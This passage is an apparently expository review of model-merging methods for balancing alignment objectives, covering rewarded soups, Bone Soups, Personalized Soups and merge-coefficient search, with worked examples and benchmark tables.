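| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
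| 1 (instruct) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the merge is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and has half the calibration error of the instruct model. It beats the instruct model's accuracy by more than four points for the 12B and 27B models, but only marginally for smaller ones. On these two measures alone, the merge dominates the instruct model, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier call such a merge a "sweet spot".

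In the other two columns, instruction following drops by 30 points and safety falls to the level of the base model. Choosing at random between the base and instruct models, with equal probability, would average 64.8 on ToxiGen, far above the merge's 43.3. At λ = 0.9, the merge keeps almost all of the instruction following but scores 58.2 on ToxiGen, while choosing the instruct model 90% of the time and the base model otherwise would average 82.1.

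The authors urge developers to test any merge for safety, but also argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B slightly contradict this, since the merges score 57.8 to 59.3 on ToxiGen and the base model scores 60.3. The sudden drop near the instruct model also supports part of the case for a single model, because it shows that a developer can't assume a setting close to a tested one is about as safe. Every setting on a dial would therefore need its own tests.

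### Merging models found in the wild

In most of these experiments, one team trained the ingredients for separate purposes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead took publicly available fine-tuned models, whose training may overlap or conflict. They used four starting models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets of two to ten versions, and all twelve together, then measured average accuracy on sixteen benchmarks. The starting models averaged 55.3%, and the merges changed this by the following number of points:

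| Method | Two models merged | Twelve models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest of these five methods, did best, but it helped only when several models were merged, and then by only about a point. A sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions in a merged update. Adding it to task arithmetic with all twelve models made little difference (+1.07).

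TIES could help or harm the model only slightly, because Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each task vector and multiplied the merged change by 0.1, settings they had chosen in earlier tests. Model Stock also stays close to the starting model, since it pulls the average back towards it when the models being merged differ widely. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which gives every direction in the merged update equal strength, moved the weights much further. Despite its losses here, TSV-Merge came second in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Hitit and colleagues say the likely reason is that such methods assume each model's changes form a coherent direction, which may not be true of models downloaded at random.

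They also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tuned model for three of the four starting models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where even the merge of all twelve fell 0.58 points short. But this comparison is unreliable, because some individual models in the same table score higher than the supposed best one, including three-quarters of those based on Qwen3-4B. The comparison with the starting models doesn't have this problem.

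A smaller test supports using one merged model when its component models have distinct roles. Hitit and colleagues merged models tuned for mathematics with models tuned for medicine, and the result did almost as well in each field as a merge of only that field's models.

The sixteen benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about conflicts over how a model should answer. The twelve versions of Llama-3.2-3B include one tuned for safety and one "abliterated", or edited to stop it from refusing requests. The merged model's average accuracy can't show whether it behaves more like the safety-tuned version or the abliterated one.

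## The case for averaging single-objective models on demand

A developer who keeps the models that went into a merge can make a new merge whenever someone wants a different balance. If two people ask about taking two medicines together, one can get an answer from a merge that leans towards helpfulness and the other from a merge that leans towards harmlessness, even though the developer trained only two models. Rame and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as rewarded soups. The name comes from model soups, but the models in a rewarded soup share their training settings and differ in their objectives.

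### Mixing weights instead of rewards

The developer starts with one pretrained, instruction-tuned model, fine-tunes N copies of it by reinforcement learning, each on a single reward, and stores them. Once the developer knows a user's preferences, they merge the copies with a range of coefficients, test each merged model on validation prompts, and keep the one that scores highest on the user's mix of rewards.

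The standard alternative is scalarisation, which mixes the rewards instead of the model weights. Small changes in preference can need quite different models, so covering every user requires a fine grid of settings. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Each setting needs its own training run, whereas a rewarded soup needs one run per objective.

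Rame and colleagues also measured this saving by averaging the weighted reward over users with evenly spread preferences. They found that direct training needed many more than two runs to match a soup made from two runs. The comparison somewhat favours the soup, because they averaged over all possible sets of weightings for the direct runs, including badly spaced ones that a sensible developer would avoid.

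### Two hypotheses and a lemma

Rewarded soups rest on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, the condition that every reward of a merge is at least the interpolated reward of its ingredients:

Rₖ(Σ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ).

The second hypothesis is that the set of all merges,

{Σ λᵢθᵢ : λᵢ ≥ 0, Σ λᵢ = 1},

is a Pareto coverage set, meaning that for every point on the Pareto front it contains a model with those scores.

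The second hypothesis is much stronger. Suppose the ingredients score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their equal merge scores (0.55, 0.55). This merge satisfies the first hypothesis, since it beats choosing an ingredient at random, which averages (0.5, 0.5). But if direct training can reach (0.7, 0.7) and no merge can, the second hypothesis is false.

The second hypothesis implies that if a user's reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, some merge is optimal for that user. The model that maximises this sum lies on the front, so under the hypothesis some merge has the same scores and therefore the same weighted sum.

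The first hypothesis can't support this conclusion, so the lemma depends on the second. If the second holds only approximately, though, users lose little. When the merges come within 0.05 of every point on the front on each objective, a user's weighted score falls by at most 0.05, because the preference weights sum to 1. The lemma shows that suitable coefficients exist but doesn't identify them. It also doesn't cover users whose preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum, such as the reader who values an answer at the lower of its two scores.

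### What the experiments compared

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards, tuned to follow instructions and then trained with LoRA adapters. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. Rame and colleagues ran similar tests on models for images and movement. When they had a full front from direct training, they usually compared it with the front from averaging by measuring the area each left uncovered relative to an ideal point. A smaller area is better.

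| Task | Rewards | Direct training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Several weightings | Uncovered area 0.367 merged, 0.340 direct |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, faithfulness | Several weightings | Uncovered area 1.176 merged, 1.186 direct |
| Technical answers, film reviews, assistant | Two models of general answer quality | Equal weights only | Merged front passes through the direct model |
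| Image captions | Two measures of word overlap | Several weightings | Uncovered area 0.140 for both |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Several weightings | Merged front is better |
| Simulated running | Speed, with and without a penalty on effort | Equal weights only | Direct model is slightly better |

On news summaries, merging left about 8% more area uncovered than direct training did, and on Reddit summaries about 1% less. Neither approach has a clear lead, but merging needed far fewer runs. The merges did better than the interpolated scores in every row, as the first hypothesis requires.

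For technical answers, film reviews and the assistant, the only direct comparison was at μ = (0.5, 0.5). A merged front that passes through this point could still fall short at other weightings. Both reward models in these tasks also scored whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so they were closer to two measures of one quality than to two conflicting objectives. None of the language experiments set a helpfulness reward against a harmlessness reward, although that conflict is a main reason for wanting a range of trade-offs.

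A news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires shows what changing the coefficients does. The completeness model included the United Nations, the US embassy and the no-go zones they had declared, until it reached the length limit mid-sentence. The faithfulness model wrote only: "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The merges in between dropped details as the faithfulness model's share grew. But three of them said that nine people had died, a figure neither original model gave, so a merge can write something that isn't a blend of the original models' answers.

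For the assistant, Rame and colleagues also trained four models, one per reward model, and averaged them equally. They took the result as confirmation that the method extends beyond two rewards, but they tested only one of many possible weightings. In captioning, an equal average of five models improved on the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained to maximise. Captioning also gave the best evidence on how to choose coefficients. Setting λ = μ came close to the best result, as did choosing λ on separate validation data.

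Averaging did less well in other tests. When one of the captioning rewards was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others, direct training did better. Direct training also did better in image generation after the researchers added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images, a reward that tended to be higher for low-quality images. In a task that required locating small, medium and large objects, averaging the three specialists only recovered the starting model's performance.

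Rame and colleagues also found that they could improve a captioning front by adding a model trained directly on both rewards as an ingredient. Merging only single-objective models had therefore missed some achievable trade-offs, so the second hypothesis wasn't strictly true. Bone Soups later trained all its ingredients on mixed rewards, and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) credits this with bringing merges closer to the front.

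Since the true front is unknown, all these comparisons use directly trained models as a stand-in. In the image-generation result, merges beat those models, which means the models weren't on the true front. Matching directly trained models in other experiments therefore doesn't prove that merges are on the true front. Rame and colleagues suggest that merging sometimes outperforms direct training because averaging also smooths out random variation between training runs.

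### Why averaging could work

The theoretical support treats each reward as a smooth hill in weight space, with its peak at the model trained on that reward. In the simplest version, the hill falls away equally fast in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²,

where ηᵢ is the steepness of hill i. The weighted sum Σ μᵢRᵢ then has its maximum at a merge with coefficients proportional to μᵢηᵢ. Merges are optimal for every such user, but λ equals μ only when the hills are equally steep. If the helpfulness hill is four times as steep as the harmlessness hill, a user who values both equally needs λ = (0.8, 0.2).

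Real rewards are steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The helpfulness model sits at (0, 0) and the harmlessness model at (1, 1), with

helpfulness = 1 − (10a² + b²)/11,

harmlessness = 1 − ((a − 1)² + 10(b − 1)²)/11.

Each ingredient scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The equal merge, (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.75 on both, well above the coin toss. But the best balanced model, at (1/11, 10/11), scores 0.92 on both. It takes *a* mostly from the helpfulness model, because helpfulness is sensitive to *a*, and *b* mostly from the harmlessness model. A merge with one coefficient per model can't reach this point, because it must mix both weights in the same proportion.

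Rame and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for two quadratic rewards whose curvature is aligned, meaning that the same set of directions describes both hills. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any one direction. If each ingredient falls short by the same amount Δ on the other's objective, the bound for a user with equal weights simplifies to

loss ≤ (Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))².

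The loss is zero when M = 1, at most about 3% of Δ when M = 2, and at most about 17% when M = 10, which is the loss in the example. Conflicting rewards are likely to have a larger M, and training on them may also push the single-objective models further apart. The researchers therefore expect worse results when rewards are fully antagonistic, which fits the unsafe-image experiment.

All of this assumes that the models' weights are close together, since a quadratic approximates the reward well only over short distances. Closeness also supports a second explanation, that averaging weights approximates averaging the models' predictions, with an error that shrinks with the square of the distance between them. In captioning, averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the weights, but it required running both models. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference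 Alignment* (2025) extends the theory from quadratic rewards to other smooth, strongly concave ones, but only near the models being averaged. There are theoretical counterexamples outside such conditions.

Later measurements suggest that reinforcement learning does make limited changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after preference tuning or other reinforcement learning, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. These figures don't show how far the other weights moved. Separate runs also tended to change the same weights more often than chance would predict, so models tuned on different rewards could still interfere.

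Models may need more than a shared starting point to average well. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training on two tasks, still got good trade-off fronts, and concluded that the shared start was the only condition for connectivity. Song and Zheng call it the most important condition. However, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports that some pairs of models tuned from the same base by different methods connected smoothly, while a pair that included a DPO model had a sharp barrier between them. Developers who want to average models on demand should probably train them all with the same algorithm, as Rame and colleagues did within each task in their rewarded soups experiments.

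More recent support comes from larger models and doesn't depend on reward models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs, and scored the programs by running them. A loose reward required passing only tests with small inputs, which slow programs can pass, while a strict reward required passing every test. On hard problems, stricter training produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, and the share of problems solved barely changed. Merging one loosely trained model with one strictly trained model reproduced the trade-off that otherwise required a series of training runs. The two rewards were closely related, though, since any program that passes the strict tests also passes the loose ones.

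Averaging models trained on different rewards has also been used for production-scale image models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an equal-weight average of the models from two runs, one with rewards designed to prevent reward hacking and one without. Because the recipe fixes the ratio, it produces one compromise model rather than a range of trade-offs.

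### Personalized Soups

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to preferences that users state outright. They tuned Tulu-7B separately for six preferences in three opposed pairs: simple or expert language, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. A user picks one from each pair, and the system merges the three matching models. Six models therefore cover eight combinations, and with ten pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024.

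The main alternative to merging was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's choices written into the prompt. In comparisons that had a winner, GPT-4 preferred the merged models' answers 53% of the time, but human judges preferred them only 44% of the time. Both methods beat ordinary prompting on average. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic tones, they had to train only two more models for merging, but had to retrain the single model on all sixteen combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models' answers 59% of the time.

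The experiment supports merging as a way to combine preferences with little compute, but it is weaker evidence about trade-offs, because the system never merged two opposed models, such as the concise and the thorough one, and users couldn't ask for something in between.

### Choosing the balance after training

The ethical argument for offering a range of trade-offs is older than rewarded soups. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes how engineers usually set the reward weights, train a system, look at its behaviour, then adjust the weights and try again. The guide calls this "semi-blind", because the engineers see only the trade-offs they happen to try, and doubling the weight on an objective needn't double the result. This process also leaves engineers making decisions that belong to others. In the guide's reservoir example, a government should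 decide how much flood risk to accept for better irrigation, and it can decide more sensibly after seeing the options.

Keeping the objectives separate also makes a decision easier to dispute. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner learns little from hearing that swerving would have lowered a combined reward by 3.451. If the owner hears that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, they can object that the risk was worth taking. Rame and colleagues argue in their slides on rewarded soups that a non-technical committee could oversee the balance in a similar way. But the committee would need to see each merge's scores, because they couldn't tell from the coefficients alone how a model behaves.

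The argument also concerns people whose preferences differ from the average. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model trained on their pooled judgements learns to be direct, which suits the 40% badly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly argues that there is a limit to how pluralistic a single final model can be.

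The annotators may not represent the users either. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker", and cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data. In their view, models trained this way are already personalised to the annotators and the companies that instruct them. A rewarded soup would at least let users move away from that default, as often as they like, without retraining.

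How far users can adjust the model depends on the reward models, each of which still averages the judgements of its own annotators. A user who disagrees with most annotators about which answers are harmful gains nothing from changing the weight on the majority's idea of harmlessness. That user needs a new reward model trained on different judgements. Rewarded soups make it easy to add one because the existing fine-tuned models don't have to change, but somebody still has to collect the data and decide whose views deserve a reward model.

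Kirk and colleagues warn that personalisation could reinforce people's biases and deepen political divisions, and propose that governments and companies set limits within which users can choose. Rame and colleagues agree, and suggest that carefully inspected ingredients could set those limits. But inspecting the ingredients doesn't establish that the merges between them are safe, as the sudden drop in Gemma 3's safety score near the instruct model showed.

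## The case for training the ingredients on mixed rewards

In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues train every ingredient on mixed rewards, whereas Rame and colleagues added one mixed-reward ingredient to a captioning soup. Xie and colleagues agree that developers should merge models on demand, but argue against using ingredients trained on one reward each, because that training leaves out the other objectives the merged model will have to balance. They call their mixed-reward ingredients backbone models, which gives the method its name.

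### Two hills with different shapes

Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has only two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Training on r₁ alone leads to (1, 1), where r₁ = 0 and r₂ = −20. Training on r₂ alone leads to (3, −1), where r₁ = −8 and r₂ = 0. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, a rewarded soup with λ = μ averages the two models and gets (2, 0). This merge scores −1 − 1 = −2 on r₁ and −1 − 4 = −5 on r₂, so the user's weighted sum of rewards is −3.5.

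The best point for this user is where the slope of the weighted sum is zero. For x, this requires (x − 1) + (x − 3) = 0, so x = 2. For y, it requires (y − 1) + 4(y + 1) = 0, so y = −0.6. The weighted sum there is −2.6. The average has the right x but the wrong y. In the y direction, r₂ is four times as steep as r₁, so the best compromise lies closer to r₂'s peak.

The best point scores (−3.56, −1.64), so it doesn't dominate the average, which scores (−2, −5) and does better on r₁. But the average is not on the Pareto front, because the point (1.6, −0.263), which is the best one for μ = (0.7, 0.3), scores about (−1.96, −4.13) and is better on both rewards.

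Other merging coefficients don't fix this. All merges of the two models lie on the straight line y = 2 − x. The models on the front lie on a curve,

x = 1 + 2w, y = (1 − 5w)/(1 + 3w),

where w is the preference weight on r₂. The line and the curve meet only at their ends, so for every merge in between, some other model is better on both rewards.

Now suppose the developer trains one model on 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ and the other on 0.4r₁ + 0.6r₂. The first run ends at (1.8, −5/11) and the second at (2.2, −5/7). Their average is about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point.

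| Model | Weights | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-objective models, λ = μ | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.50 |
| Single-objective models, best λ | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Mixed-reward models, averaged | (2, −0.58) | −3.51 | −1.69 | −2.60 |
| Best possible | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

In the second row, averaging the single-objective models equally leaves this user 0.90 worse off than the best possible model would. Most of that loss, 0.64, comes from picking the wrong point on the line, and better coefficients, λ = (2/7, 5/7), would recover it. The remaining 0.26 is lost because the line misses the front, and no choice of coefficients can recover it.

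### How Bone Soup works

Bone Soup needs as many full training runs as there are objectives, like a rewarded soup. A matrix B sets the reward mix for each run, with one column per model. With two objectives it is:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of r₁ | β | 1 − β |
| Share of r₂ | 1 − β | β |

With n objectives, each model's reward mix gives weight β to its main reward and (1 − β)/(n − 1) to each of the others. The developer trains each model on its own mix by reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Setting β = 1 makes B the identity matrix and recovers the single-objective models of a rewarded soup.

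Xie and colleagues keep β between 0.5 and 1, and try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If β is too low, the models learn nearly the same behaviour, and changing the coefficients gives users little control. B must also be invertible, because the next step uses its inverse.

When a user states preference weights μ, the developer looks for coefficients that make the ingredients' reward mixes add up to μ. This means solving Bλ = μ, so

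λ = B⁻¹μ.

For two objectives, the solution is

λ₁ = (μ₁ − (1 − β)) / (2β − 1), λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

A user whose preferences match one of the training mixes gets that model unchanged. A user who wants something more extreme than either mix gets a negative coefficient, as these examples show:

| Preference weights μ | λ when β = 0.6 | λ when β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
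| (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (2.5, −1.5) | (1.17, −0.17) |
| (1, 0) | (3, −2) | (1.33, −0.33) |

With two objectives, a preference weight below 1 − β or above β requires a negative coefficient. On a grid in steps of 0.1, this affects eight of the eleven preferences when β = 0.6 and four when β = 0.8. With three objectives, a weight below (1 − β)/2 on any of them requires a negative coefficient.

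Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage. Earlier work found useful negative coefficients by trial and error, whereas Bone Soup calculates them from the rewards, and they let a merge reach regions that ordinary averaging can't. But the calculation assumes that moving beyond an ingredient continues the trend between the ingredients, which is only approximately true. In the worked example with β = 0.6, a user who cares only about r₁ gets

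3 × (1.8, −0.455) − 2 × (2.2, −0.714) ≈ (1, 0.06).

This scores −0.87 on r₁, while the model trained on r₁ alone scores 0.

This is because Bone Soup's merges also lie on a straight line. A rewarded soup's line meets the curve of best models at the curve's two ends, while Bone Soup's line crosses it at the two training mixes. Bone Soup is therefore most accurate for moderate preferences and least accurate for extreme ones. In this example, users who put between about 11% and 89% of their weight on r₁ get a higher weighted sum from Bone Soup than from a rewarded soup with λ = μ, and all other users get a lower one. For developers who can train more models than there are rewards, Rame and colleagues suggest adding a few mixed-reward models to the single-reward ones and interpolating between all of them.

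Bone Soup's last step pushes the merged model θ further from the starting model θ₀:

θ_final = θ + α(θ − θ₀).

The researchers choose α from 0.1 to 0.5 on validation data, so this step lengthens the merged task vector by 10% to 50%. It doesn't depend on how the ingredients were trained, so a developer could also apply it to a rewarded soup. If a comparison applied it only to Bone Soup, gains from this step could be mistaken for gains from the mixed rewards.

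### Picking the wrong point and missing the front

In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues support the method with a theorem. The theorem uses the simplest setting from the rewarded soups paper, in which each reward falls away equally fast in all directions, but the two rewards differ in steepness, k₁ and k₂.

Let μ be the user's weight on the first objective. For any β between 0.5 and 1, the theorem states that Bone Soup gives a higher weighted sum than a rewarded soup with λ = μ whenever

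(1 − s)/2 < μ < (1 + s)/2, where s = √(2β² − 2β + 1).

Since s is always at least √2/2 (about 0.71), Bone Soup is better for at least 71% of users if their preferences are spread evenly. With β = 0.6, the guaranteed range runs from 0.14 to 0.86. The range widens as β approaches 1, but the gain shrinks to zero because the two methods converge.

The curvature assumption limits what the theorem can prove. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) shows that if two quadratic objectives have proportional curvature, meaning one is steeper than the other by the same factor in every direction, the best trade-offs lie on the straight line between the two optima. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) gives the same result for more objectives, where the best trade-offs are all the weighted averages of the optima. *BONO-Bench*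 (2026) notes that transformations that preserve the order of an objective's scores don't change the set of best trade-offs, so the objectives don't have to be exactly quadratic.

In the theorem's setting, merges of single-objective models already cover the whole front, and the only error is that setting λ = μ gives the wrong point on it. Suppose k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 4, and a user wants an equal balance. The best model is 80% of the way from θ₁ to θ₂. A rewarded soup with λ = μ is only 50% of the way, while Bone Soup with β = 0.6 is 79% of the way. But a developer who tests several merges and keeps the best, as Rame and colleagues recommend, can find the 80% point without retraining.

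Bone Soup even covers less of the front in this case. For a user who cares only about the first objective, its formula gives a point 47% of the way from θ₁ to θ₂, although the best point is θ₁. For a user who cares only about the second, it overshoots θ₂ and lands at 112%. So no user can get a model from the first 47% of the line. The theorem supports Bone Soup as a better way to turn preferences into a model without testing merges, but not as a way to reach more trade-offs.

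The worked example supports that stronger claim. Its rewards are equally steep in x, but their steepness in y differs by a factor of four. Their curvature therefore isn't proportional, and the best trade-offs lie on a curve that merges of the single-objective models miss. The gap is small, however. A user who weights the rewards equally loses 0.26 points, while the single-objective models fall 8 and 20 points short on each other's rewards.

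A developer can tell the two errors apart by testing merges across the whole range of coefficients. If the best merge for a user performs as well as a model trained directly on that user's preferences, the ingredients are good enough and only the rule for choosing coefficients needs to change. If every merge falls short, the developer needs different ingredients or a more flexible way to merge them.

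### Long-form question answering

The question-answering experiments used T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model wrote long answers to ambiguous questions using supplied texts. One reward model checked each part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent material, another checked each sentence for factual errors, and a third checked whether the whole answer was complete. Each gave +1 for a pass and −1 for an error. Xie and colleagues expect relevance and completeness to conflict, because a complete answer is likely to include some irrelevant material, and an answer limited to relevant material may leave something out.

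They trained and merged models for each pair of objectives, with these hypervolumes:

| Method | Factuality and relevance | Completeness and relevance | Factuality and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Bone Soup, β = 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Bone Soup, β = 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Bone Soup, β = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

Bone Soup did better than the rewarded soup on every pair with every β, by 1% to 25%. Its average inner product was also higher: 0.81 to 0.82 on the first pair, compared with 0.77 for the rewarded soup, 0.61 compared with 0.56 on the second, and 0.85 to 0.88 compared with 0.82 on the third. Both methods were highly controllable. Bone Soup's lowest controllability score was 0.93, on factuality and completeness, where the rewarded soup scored 0.98.

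The β with the highest hypervolume differed for each pair. Trying all three values for a fifth of the training steps adds about 60% to the training a rewarded soup needs. Xie and colleagues argue that developers can skip this search and pick any of the three. The results support this, but the gain may then be very small. With β = 0.8, the hypervolume for completeness and relevance rose only from 0.82 to 0.83.

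Direct training had hypervolumes of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16, but its fronts had too few models for a fair comparison. On the plotted fronts, Bone Soup came close to direct training for the pair of factuality and relevance and surpassed it on the other two pairs. With all three objectives together, the directly trained front dominated the rewarded soup's, and Bone Soup's dominated both. This suggests that averaging the right ingredients can produce trade-offs as good as those from direct training, although a stronger directly trained baseline might have done better.

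The researchers also merged the mixed-reward models with λ = μ, ignoring how the ingredients had been trained. These merges did worse than the rewarded soup on the pair of factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other pairs. This would be expected from the formula, because with β = 0.6, setting λ = μ gives a user who cares only about factuality a model trained on 60% factuality, so the merges cover a narrower range. Bone Soup therefore needs both its mixed-reward ingredients and its coefficient formula.

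The theorem can't account for most of the gain in hypervolume. If the only problem with a rewarded soup were that its merges landed at the wrong points on the front, together they would still trace the front, and their hypervolume would change little. Bone Soup's larger hypervolumes suggest that its merges reach better scores, as in the worked example. A curved front could explain this, but so could the final push away from the starting model or better training of the ingredients.

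Xie and colleagues also report that their method achieves larger hypervolumes than rewarded soups on LLaMA-2-7B. They later added guided decoding, which adjusts the merged model's choice of each token.

### Steadier training

The training records support the explanation that the ingredients were better trained. When Xie and colleagues trained T5-large on factuality alone, the model quickly drifted from its starting point to the limit at which training stops. Mixing in the other reward slowed this drift, especially with β at 0.6 or 0.8. The mixed-reward models ended up with higher factuality scores than the model trained only on factuality, even though factuality made up a smaller part of their reward. Training on relevance alone was similarly unstable.

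They attribute the improvement to reward models offsetting one another's errors. If one reward model mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score and the other doesn't, mixing the two reduces the error. This would be a practical reason to mix rewards even if the best trade-offs lay on a straight line.

The worked example also doesn't fully explain the results. It assumes that training on r₁ alone finds the best possible model for r₁, so no mixed-reward model can beat that model on r₁. In the experiments, however, the mixed-reward models beat the single-objective model on factuality. Merges extrapolated from the mixed-reward models also outscored the single-objective models at the extremes, where the example predicts that Bone Soup will do worse. The single-objective models were evidently not the best possible for their rewards, and some of Bone Soup's advantage probably came from comparing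 it with a rewarded soup made from poorly trained ingredients. A lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model might improve those ingredients without mixing the rewards.

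## The case for searching or learning the merge

Only developers who train the models they merge can train them on mixed rewards. Others start from finished models, often downloaded ones whose training data is private, and can change only how they combine them. In the two-hill example from *Bone Soups*, better coefficients recovered most of what an equal merge lost, and mixing x and y in different proportions would recover the rest. Some researchers therefore search for good coefficients or train them, and use several per model where one is too few.

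### Predicting the scores of untested merges

Testing a merge is slow, because the merged model has to answer a set of validation questions for every objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, test a few merges and predict the scores of the rest:

1. Draw random coefficients c₁ to c_N, add the task vectors to the starting model in those proportions, and score the merge on every task. Repeat this for a few dozen merges.
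2. For each task, fit a quadratic surrogate, score(c) ≈ e + bᵀc + ½cᵀAc, to the measured scores. For accuracies, an S-shaped function keeps the predictions between 0 and 1.
3. Run an evolutionary search on the surrogates, where each trial costs almost nothing, and keep the coefficients whose predicted scores no others dominate.

The surrogate has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 unknown numbers per task, which is 6 for two tasks and 45 for eight. A quadratic should fit well if the fine-tuned models are close to the starting model. In the two-hill example, it fits perfectly. If λ is the second model's share, the merges score r₁ = −8λ² and r₂ = −20(1 − λ)², so testing any three merges determines both curves. The developer could then calculate the best merge for every user.

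Most of the experiments used an image model tuned for up to eight classification tasks. The baseline, direct search, tests many more merges and keeps the non-dominated ones.

| Tasks | Merges tested by MAP | Merges tested by direct search | MAP's win rate | Fit of the surrogate (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 200 | 49.8% | 0.95 |
| 4 | 60 | 300 | 50.7% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 100 | 500 | 60.7% | 0.94 |
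| 8 | 250 | 1,000 | 65.6% | 0.87 |

The win rate compares points from the two fronts in pairs, one task at a time, and counts how often MAP's point scores higher. With two tasks, MAP needs about a seventh as many tests as direct search to match it. But the win rate doesn't measure how much of the front a method covers. The balanced model B from the earlier example has a win rate of exactly 50% against the extremes A and C, although it covers only the middle of the front.

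MAP's advantage with eight tasks comes partly from the weakness of direct search, which would need 390,625 tests to try even five values per coefficient. A more practical comparison gave each method 250 tests to find merges that kept every task at 65% or more of its specialist's accuracy. MAP found some, and direct search found none.

To reduce the number of tests further, MAP can merge models in pairs and then merge the results. On four tasks, this lowered the best accuracy on texture recognition from 61.7% to 50.7%. The pairwise method also requires the user's preferences in advance, so it no longer offers a range of trade-offs. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that MAP doesn't handle fronts with dents. It also can't detect whether two tasks conflict, and it gives unstable results if one merge is best at both.

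### Choosing each test by expected hypervolume

MAP's basic version picks all its test merges before seeing any scores. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to pick the next one. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* fits a Gaussian process to each objective, a statistical model that gives every untested merge a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. It then tests the merge x with the largest expected gain in hypervolume,

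E[HV(S ∪ {x}) − HV(S)],

where S is the set of merges tested so far. A merge can rank highly because its predicted scores are good or because they are uncertain enough that it might extend the front. After each test, the method refits the model and chooses again.

The researchers merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, and then added a third model for code. Guided search tested 4 to 18 starting merges and then 100 more, while random search tested 100. Both searches used 30% of each benchmark's questions, and the researchers re-scored the resulting fronts on the other 70%. The table gives the average hypervolume on that 70%, with guided search first and random search second. Values are comparable only within a row.

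| Models merged | Linear | TIES | Four blocks of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, two models | 0.066 / 0.066 | 0.085 / 0.074 | 0.074 / 0.068 |
| Qwen3-4B, three models | 0.013 / 0.013 | 0.018 / 0.015 | 0.016 / 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two models | 0.104 / 0.102 | 0.115 / 0.076 | 0.106 / 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three models | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.043 / 0.006 | 0.063 / 0.029 |

Guided search did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but it barely helped with linear merges of two models. These have a single coefficient, so 100 random values leave few gaps in its range. A developer with two models can test evenly spaced values instead.

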